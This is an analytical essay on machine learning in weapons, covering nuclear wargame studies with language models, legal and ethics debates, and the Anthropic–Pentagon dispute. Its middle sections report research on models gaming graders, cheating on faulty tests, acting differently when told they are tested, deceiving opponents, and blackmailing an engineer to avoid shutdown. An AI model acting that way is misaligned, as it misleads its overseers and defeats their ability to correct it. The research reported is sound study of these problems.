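In a hypothetical example, an army trains a classifier on equal numbers of photographs of tanks and civilian trucks. It took most of the tank pictures on a muddy training ground and most of the truck pictures at a paved depot, so the background indicates the right vehicle in 98 percent of the photographs. The vehicle's shape does so in only 90 percent, because of dust and awkward angles. For simplicity, the example assumes that the network can detect only these two clues and that errors in one are independent of errors in the other.

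The average penalty is then lowest when each clue's weight equals the logarithm of its odds of being right. That is ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2, for shape and ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, for background. A clue's weight is added to the score if it points to a tank and subtracted if it points to a truck, and a positive total means "tank". Because background has the larger weight, it determines the answer whenever the two clues disagree.

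The engineers test the classifier on pictures they had set aside from the same two places, and it is right 98 percent of the time. The army then uses it over a muddy farm road. Even a truck with a perfectly clear shape scores 3.9 − 2.2 = 1.7 there, which corresponds to an 84 percent probability of being a tank, so the classifier labels every truck on that road a tank.

The remedy is to add training photographs of trucks in mud and tanks on paving until the background matches the vehicle only half the time. The background's weight then falls to ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero, and the network relies on shape. It is now right 90 percent of the time both on the farm road and on the original test pictures, where the earlier version scored 98 percent. An army that used the original test to choose between the two would therefore pick the earlier version, even though it attacks farmers.

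Outside the military, a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Real networks can pick up thousands of clues, many of which no engineer would think to check.

### Three different fears

People who worry about machine intelligence in weapons may fear that the software will make mistakes nobody can predict, that it will pursue its training objective in ways its makers did not intend, or that it will have aims that conflict with those of its users.

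The mud classifier makes a mistake that nobody predicted. Loosely, it also met its objective in an unintended way, since relying on mud was an effective way to lower the penalty. But it doesn't pursue anything, because after training it only turns each picture into a number. The main evidence about unintended objectives and conflicting aims comes from general-purpose language models that can plan, write code and use other software, so it is weak evidence about target recognition in today's drones.

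### Language models in simulated crises

The most direct evidence on how such models would handle military decisions comes from games in which they play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

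In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

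At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, a side at least threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding or surrendering.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it, and only once. The other two cases came from a rule meant to imitate accidents, which sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. A critique on the website LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that some of Payne's charts count these two wars as GPT-5.2's behaviour.

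GPT-5.2 changed most with the situation. In games without a deadline, its median peak was 175 on the game's 1,000-point scale of escalation, which means nuclear posturing without any use. In games with a deadline, it was 900, beyond the point of threatening a strategic attack. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious to a fault, since it lost all of those games against other models. (The deadlines came with different storylines, so Payne cannot be sure that time pressure alone caused the change.)

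*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, found lower rates. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, in many variations, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, the rate at which models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never did.

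These results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen's team counted single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices across both players. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the models and scenarios, and from each player reacting to an opponent who was also escalating.

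The inconsistency may matter more to a military user than the average. Jensen's team asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency did not ensure restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent model on these questions, also chose nuclear use most often.

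Details that should be irrelevant can also change a model's answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), researchers scripted nine rounds of a worsening crisis and let each model choose only the last move. They varied only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

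### A game is not a war

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear escalation through wargames, think people have read too much into these results. They think the purpose of wargames is to study how people judge and decide under pressure. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that games between language models provide data about language models, but very little about how a nuclear crisis between human leaders would unfold. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly finds that abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation.

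This is a good reason not to treat 95 percent as a forecast. The objection is weaker if the question is what a model would advise a general who asked, because then the model's behaviour is the thing to study. Even so, a model may answer differently when given real intelligence reports instead of a story about two invented countries.

Payne's rules also favoured aggression. The side that chose the more extreme action on a given turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so it is not very surprising that models told to win kept escalating. But the rules can't fully explain the escalation, because GPT-5.2 played the open-ended games under the same rules and held back even while losing.

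*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers evidence on whether the danger lies in the machine or the design. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in a border dispute between nuclear powers and let them set their own goals. The players found ways out of the dispute both before and after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then gave that side an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

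Nobody yet knows why models escalate. Panda and Reddie blame the texts models learn from, because the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. League and Dawson suspect the goals people set for the models. But they ran each version of their game only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu as Payne's did, so they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose running the game a few hundred times with one model, changing the goals and the menu separately.

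Comparisons between language models and people are also mixed. According to Jensen's review of earlier work, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), however, human participants and models both chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first.

Models may sometimes repeat history instead of assessing the situation. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. A planner that did this in a real crisis would base its advice on a past war instead of current events.

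### Learning to please the grader

Unintended objectives are hard to detect. A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever it predicts its grader will reward, as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, found a way to distinguish the two.

Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a programming job that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

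A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. More reinforcement learning had made the model more sensitive to what the grader supposedly rewarded. Both versions came from a run without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the product OpenAI released.

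Other work suggests that models can pick up misconduct from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, and the only way to pass it was to cheat in a way the instructions forbade. In the basic experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. When agents in teams could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent did.

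In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection, especially if they came before any cheat had been accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins.

Neither study involved weapons, and nobody has shown that a weapon's software behaves like this, but it might. Suppose engineers train a drone's software in a simulator that deducts points for every civilian the drone detects near a target. The software could raise its score by learning to approach from an angle where it detects fewer people. This would require no intent to harm anyone, and the software's record in the simulator would look excellent.

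Tests are also less reliable when a model answers differently because it has been told it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war, given forecasts such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half the prompts began by telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This lowered every model's average rating, and the average across models fell from about 21 to 7. The chance of success mattered most to the ratings of 17 models without the added sentence, while civilian victims mattered most for 12 models with it. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. But if a procurement office tested a planning model with prompts that made their purpose obvious, it could approve the model for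 behaviour that soldiers would never see in use.

### Aims that conflict with the users'

There is less evidence for the fear that gets the most attention. The best-known experiments put models in invented dilemmas. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer, for instance to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers looked into the causes in Claude and concluded that its safety training had mostly covered ordinary chat, and that in an unfamiliar role it fell back on patterns from the texts it had first learned from, which include many science-fiction stories where an AI misbehaves. If they are right, the blackmail was more like acting out a familiar plot than following a settled plan.

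Payne's models often deceived each other. Once Claude's games turned nuclear, most of its actions were more extreme than it had announced. But the game allowed bluffing, and Claude was misleading its opponent, not the people who had set it a task.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", though its title warns against complacency. There is no public evidence that any fielded weapon has acted on aims of its own. That part of the design argument holds for the weapons armies now use, but it is less secure for those they might build from general-purpose models.

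### Training as a design choice

Defenders of the design argument can reply that people also choose how to train a model. The strongest support for this is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study that traced the blackmail to gaps in training and tested several ways of training the behaviour out of older Claude models.

The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test, but this lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. They then tried conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma. This worked equally well with a small fraction of the data, and the model also behaved better in a broader set of checks.

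Other studies have found differences between models that fit this reply. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model in Vaid's experiments that never cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In all 84 such cases, it reported the faulty test instead. Vaid thinks differences in training may be part of the reason, though one model from one company is limited evidence.

But the researchers had to find out by experiment which training worked, and some results surprised them. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so it made the problem harder to see without doing much to fix it. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. War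 would be an unusually bad place to discover the limits of a model's good behaviour, because armies can't rehearse most of what an enemy will do.

When behaviour is learned, it is often impossible to tell whether "design" or "machine intelligence" caused a failure. When League and Dawson changed the human-written goal, the same kind of player went from compromise to nuclear war. Payne kept the storyline the same and changed the players. In his alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while Claude and Gemini had escalated to threatening strategic attacks within 16. The outcome depended on both the goal and the model.

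It is more useful to ask whether anyone could have predicted the failure before the system was in use. The mud classifier had a design error in the ordinary sense. A reviewer who looked through its training pictures might have noticed the problem in an afternoon, and more varied pictures would have fixed it. But nobody could have predicted GPT-5.2's change under a deadline by inspecting its training data, so someone had to run the games to find it.

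Engineers control what goes into training much more reliably than the behaviour that results. This weakens the premise that they can control the relevant choices, but it doesn't show that machines are to blame, because someone still decides to put a model in charge of a task when they can't predict its behaviour. If "design" includes that decision, limiting what the model may do is also a design measure, and the argument's contrast between better design and limits on machine intelligence is much weaker.

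### Target recognisers and general-purpose planners

The learned software in today's autonomous weapons mostly does narrow tasks, such as finding vehicles in an image or keeping a camera fixed on one. It can fail badly when conditions change, but it cannot model the war, make plans or recognise that it is being graded. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader wants, which a vehicle detector cannot do.

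A general-purpose model can read reports, propose targets, compare plans and write orders for other machines. Because it reads text, a prompt can reveal to the model that it is being tested, and an enemy could try to plant misleading text in what it reads.

There is little public information about how militaries use such models. The clearest case is Claude's reported role in proposing targets during the 2026 campaign against Iran. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a design for software that would draft the alternative plans a military staff presents to its commander. It cites reports that Claude already supports American operations, but notes that little research has examined how to fit AI into armies' formal planning procedures. No armed force is publicly known to have let a general-purpose model direct an attack without a person's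 approval, but armies seldom publish such things, so the lack of known cases is only limited reassurance.

According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those promises cover the decision itself, but a model that drafts the options could still influence it, for example by including a nuclear threat among them in one run and leaving it out in the next.

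## What engineers are taught and what they can refuse

Someone decides how to test a learned system, what it may do and whether to build it at all, even if nobody can predict how it will behave. People who think the danger lies in design therefore tend to put their hopes in better-trained engineers.

Past accidents suggest what the training would have to include. Safety engineering deals with harm that occurs while every part works, as when NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander. Human factors, the study of how people use equipment, deals with faults like the missing altitude display on the Vincennes. An engineer who knows the statistics of testing won't accept 300 trials without a failure as proof of a failure rate of one in 10,000. Engineers also need to know enough of the laws of war to recognise what a weapon must not do. They need ethical reasoning for the choices that remain, such as how many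 missed targets to accept in order to spare one ambulance.

Coffey, the Army officer who wants ethics education for everyone involved, gives ethics the main role. He takes his definition of "proper" design and testing from a dictionary: "correct according to social or moral rules". That definition isn't enough to justify giving ethics the main role, because a team with admirable moral views can still run too few tests.

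### What accreditation and professional codes require

ABET, the main American accreditor of engineering and computing degrees, requires engineering graduates to be able to recognise their ethical responsibilities and consider public health, safety and welfare in their designs. Computing graduates must be able to make judgements based on legal and ethical principles. But ABET leaves the content of the ethics teaching to each university, and its general criteria don't mention the laws of war, so a student could meet the ethics requirements by studying data privacy. Computer science programmes must teach probability and statistics. Accreditation is voluntary, and some leading computer science departments are not accredited.

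The codes of ethics of the two largest professional societies, the ACM for computing and the IEEE for electrical engineering, do not forbid weapons work. Under the ACM's 2018 code, people who build a system meant to cause harm must make sure the harm is ethically justified and as small as possible. They must also report risks, outside their organisation if necessary. The IEEE code puts the safety, health and welfare of the public first, which leaves a weapons engineer to decide whether "the public" includes civilians on the other side.

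The ACM's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, describes the code as "aspirational guidance" for all computing professionals, including non-members. According to the preamble of an older code that the two societies wrote together, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty". Enforcement is also weak, because the ACM can expel a member but people don't need to be members to write software. The American body that sets engineering licence exams dropped its software exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in six years.

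### Whether ethics teaching works

The Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons started Embedded EthiCS, the best-known attempt to build ethics into computing courses. A philosopher joins an existing course for a session or two. The philosopher and the course's lecturer pick an ethical problem that arises from the technical material and set an assignment on it. In a machine-learning course, for example, the problem might be discrimination. Students are supposed to learn that dealing with such problems is part of the job.

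Students at Harvard generally liked the sessions. At the University of Toronto, Diane Horton and colleagues reported in 2022 that similar modules increased students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with it. At Northeastern University, Matthew Kopec and colleagues found in 2023 that students' moral attitudes improved and that they felt better prepared for ethical problems at work. These results are encouraging, but they are based on what students said about themselves.

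Ordinary engineering courses may make students less concerned about public welfare. The sociologist Erin Cech followed more than 300 engineering students at four American colleges and reported in 2014 that this concern declined during their studies.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) directly tested the effect of a professional code on 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants responded to 11 short dilemmas, some based on questions programmers had posted online. About half first saw the ACM code, while the others read only that their fictional employer had strong ethical standards. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any of the dilemmas.

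One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during inspections. Of the professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 out of 49 (43 percent) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 out of 56 (38 percent) of those who didn't see it. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 13 points lower to 24 points higher among those who saw the code.

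Knowing about the scandal may have helped more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it afterwards had agreed to write the software, while 12 of the other 44 had, though students who follow the news may differ in other ways too. McNamara and colleagues suggest that teaching with real cases could be effective. If they are right, an hour on the Patriot shootdowns might prepare a weapons engineer better than an hour on the ACM code.

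Teaching can change what people do as well as what they say. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned more than 1,300 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then looked at receipts from campus restaurants. The share of purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. But students don't need permission to change their lunch orders, whereas an engineer who wants to change a weapon needs a manager's approval and usually the customer's.

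In a 2023 study, David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns at work, including military uses of their software. Many had recognised a problem without the help of a course, but even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't get it fixed because of their employers' incentives or their own insecure position.

None of these studies measured whether trained engineers build safer products. A researcher could test this by giving the same specification to several teams, training half of them, and having independent testers count the hazards left in each design. The claim that better education would make autonomous weapons safer is plausible, but it will remain largely untested until someone does this for weapons, or at least for other safety-critical systems.

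### From a principle to a test

Developers can also get guidance written for military work. The IEEE Standards Association's 2024 framework for defence systems sets out the decisions people must make at each stage of a system's life, starting before development. *Responsible by Design*, the 2025 report of a global commission that the Dutch government set up on military AI, recommends that developers build legal and ethical requirements into systems from the start.

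Both approaches have much in common with value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s. Designers work out whom a technology affects and which values are at stake, ask those people what matters to them, and examine how each technical choice supports or undermines those values. Asking the people affected is difficult for a weapon, because designers can't interview the enemy's ambulance crews, though they could ask medics from their own army or from aid organisations.

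Nearly everyone accepts that medical vehicles should be spared, and the Geneva Conventions forbid attackers to target them. A vehicle can lose this protection if its crew uses it to harm the enemy, but normally only after the crew has ignored a warning. An engineer who knows this rule would design the weapon to break off an attack on an ambulance and leave a person to decide whether it has become a target.

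The software also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Suppose it estimates a probability p that a vehicle is medical. Let C be the harm of destroying an ambulance and V the value of destroying a real troop carrier. On a simple weighing of the two, an attack is worth making only if pC is less than (1 − p)V, which means

p < V / (V + C).

A classifier that picks the likelier label lets a weapon fire whenever the chance that the target is an ambulance is below 50 percent, which treats destroying an ambulance and missing a troop carrier as equally bad. If destroying the ambulance is 999 times as bad, the limit falls to 0.1 percent. An engineer who never thinks about this limit still builds one into the weapon. Setting it is a moral and military judgement, so a commander with legal advice should do it, but the engineer has to know that the decision is needed.

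The next step is to write a testable requirement, for instance that the weapon wrongly attacks no more than one in 1,000 of the medical vehicles it meets. By the three-over-n rule, showing this takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Testers would want that many for each of four cases, or about 12,000 in total: clearly marked ambulances in daylight, the same vehicles at night, ambulances with mud over the red cross, and unmarked civilian pickups carrying the wounded.

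The weapon would probably fail to recognize that pickups carrying the wounded are protected. The law protects them because of what they are doing, and a red cross only makes that visible, so a camera may have nothing to detect. More training pictures won't help much. The remaining remedy is to keep the weapon away from roads that lead to hospitals, so careful design work can show that limits on where commanders may use the weapon are also needed.

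It also needs a customer who wants it. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (the defence secretary's current title), issued an AI strategy whose subsection on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

### Whether armies can judge what they buy

An army can insist on good engineering only if it can recognise it. In a 2017 paper for Chatham House, a London think tank, Missy Cummings argued that commercial technology companies were drawing the best engineers away from defence. Armies without enough engineers may buy autonomous systems whose limits they don't understand. The shortage would matter more under her later proposal to certify weapons, because certification needs people who can tell a good test from a bad one.

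The evidence since then mostly supports her. The GAO reported in December 2023 that the Pentagon had not defined its AI workforce, so the Pentagon could not say how many such specialists it had or needed. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational testing to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The Senate bill of June 2026 would require this office to certify autonomous weapons.

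In June 2025 the US Army tried to bring in outside expertise by making four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Shyam Sankar of Palantir and others from Meta and OpenAI. They know far more about software than most officers do and can help the Army understand a product. But their companies want to sell software to the military, so they are poorly placed to advise against buying it.

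### Google and Project Maven

Some engineers have tried to stop military work instead of improving it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review. Robert Work, who had set up Maven when he was deputy defence secretary, argued that it might save lives.

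The protest led Google to let its Maven contract expire and publish principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But Maven continued, and Palantir became the main contractor for the Maven Smart System, with a contract worth up to about $1.3 billion by 2025. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security.

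### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 it was Anthropic's leaders who refused. Much of what is known about the dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for the company.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, or change the model or switch it off after delivery.

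In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. His objection on weapons was therefore to the technology as it stood at the time. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

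Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

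Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, though Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The bombing of Iran began the next day, and Claude reportedly helped to propose targets.

The government gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that the company wanted to approve operational decisions. By his account, its leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation when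 talking to a software vendor, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

The claim about sabotage weakened in court, where the government backed away from its argument that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, to say "I think we are very close here."

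The argument about authority is stronger. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the related appeals case. Joel Thayer of the institute objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a poor reason to forbid contractors to buy Claude for work unrelated to the military.

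Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In early rulings, Lin sided with Anthropic in March, while the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused in April to suspend the designation during "an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Lin issued a final ruling on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September.

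| | California court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on military procurement | A 2018 act on federal supply chains |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Procedure | Unfair, with no hearing beforehand | Fair, with prompt notice and a chance to respond |
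| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

The courts split partly because the two laws are worded differently. The appeals court's majority held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the argument over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had given the refusals less weight. In the incident the government cited most, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

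Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), she thought Congress had meant the act for hostile actors who use deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade group, supported Anthropic in court, but its worry is relevant to the design argument. Engineers who make a model refuse certain tasks are building in a safeguard, and the ruling lets the Pentagon exclude their company because of it.

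On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Going by these reports, the appeals ruling still stood at the start of December.

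By then the Pentagon had replaced Claude. It had missed its own six-month deadline, and in September it was still preparing to move its classified work to other models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Sankar, the Palantir executive and reserve officer, said the change had no operational impact, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. He may be right, but he had an interest in saying this because Palantir runs the Maven system, which had to switch models.

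### Whether refusal reduces the danger

Whether an engineer's refusal makes the world safer depends on how likely someone else is to do the work and how dangerous their version would be. If the chance of a replacement is q, and the replacement's version would be k times as dangerous as the refuser's, refusing lowers the expected danger only if qk is less than 1. For example, if the replacement's version would be 20 percent more dangerous, refusing raises the expected danger by 20 percent when a replacement is certain, but lowers it by 28 percent when the chance of a replacement is 60 percent.

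In both American cases q was close to 1. Palantir took over Maven, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memorandum. Outsiders have not been able to check who was right, and no public test compares Claude with its replacements on military tasks, so k is unknown.

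Staying has value only if the people who stay can change the product. Matt Jaffe stayed at RCA and still lost the argument about the altitude display. Anthropic had more influence than a single engineer, and for a while it kept both limits in its contract, but it lost that influence once the Pentagon insisted on removing them. If it had agreed, it could still have trained its models carefully and warned officials about their weaknesses, but it would also have been supplying models for a use in which it thought they were likely to make deadly mistakes.

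Refusal can have effects besides stopping the work. Replacing Claude took the Pentagon more than seven months, which might be long enough for a legislature to act or for testers to find a fault. The lawsuits also made public what the Pentagon had asked for and why Anthropic thought Claude was unready. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their companies stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. If most of the few companies that can build such models refused the same use, q would fall sharply, at least until the government trained its own model or forced one of the companies to cooperate.

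An individual engineer is much easier to replace than a company, and has less protection. American law protects defence contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but generally not those who decline an assignment. Reporting a specific fault may therefore be safer for the engineer than refusing the work, and more useful, because the next engineer will have a record of the problem. Reporting does little good if the engineer objects to the weapon's purpose, since there is no fault to report. Only a rule that binds every supplier would keep a rival from taking over that work, and governments would have to make it.

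## What governments have agreed and where they divide

Governments have discussed such a rule in Geneva since 2014 but still do not have one. The parties to the CCW held three annual informal meetings of experts, then set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 to continue the work, according to Digital Watch.

In 2019 the Group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. Most restate points that no government disputed, such as that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that accountability cannot pass to a machine. Two are relevant to the design argument: risk assessment should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying these weapons, and policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology. The second comes close to accepting that the weapons have no aims of their own. The Group's report that year also listed ways to reduce risk, including rigorous testing, training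 and "readily understandable" controls, but left each government to decide how much of this to do.

In 2023 the parties gave the Group three more years to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the words of a document from the United Nations (2025). An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration. Governments that disagreed about whether to have a treaty could therefore work on the same text and put off the argument about its legal force.

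### What the September report contains

The Group adopted its report by consensus after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The official date is 4 September 2026, although Human Rights Watch reports that the session ended in the early hours of the 5th. (The chair, Robert in den Bosch, had proposed stopping the clock.)

The report defines the weapons and describes human control. It also contains what in den Bosch called a broad range of measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, according to a United Nations transcript from the following week. Drafts listed these measures as legal review, realistic testing, training, understandable interfaces and steps against bias. The table shows the status of several design duties after the adoption, based on delegations' statements and Human Rights Watch's list of deletions.

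| Duty | Position after the adoption |
|---|---|
| Legal review of a new weapon | Included, but Turkey recorded that each state reviews according to its own obligations |
| New review after a modification | No agreement |
| Testing and evaluation | Technical details missing, according to France |
| Effects that people can understand | Included |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Deleted |
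| Limits on a weapon's changes to its own mission | Missing, according to France |
| Safeguards against bias | In the draft of 3 September; not on Human Rights Watch's list of deletions |

The gap on modifications is serious because software changes often. In the hypothetical ambulance case, the original weapon could have passed its legal review, and an update introduced the fault. France and the United States both listed reviews of modified weapons among the subjects that need more work.

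France's point about mission changes is harder to interpret. On 4 September, Turkey spoke as if the text still had a paragraph on mission parameters, but a week later France listed limits on mission changes as missing. Delegates probably cut or weakened the rule in the final hours.

Even the requirement on understanding is weaker than it looks. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, in den Bosch said while the text was still a draft that it is difficult to ensure that anyone understands a weapon, so he had changed the paragraph to ensure only that its effects "can be understood". A manufacturer could arguably meet that requirement by supplying a good manual, even if no commander read it. The tracing condition for human control requires actual understanding from at least one person.

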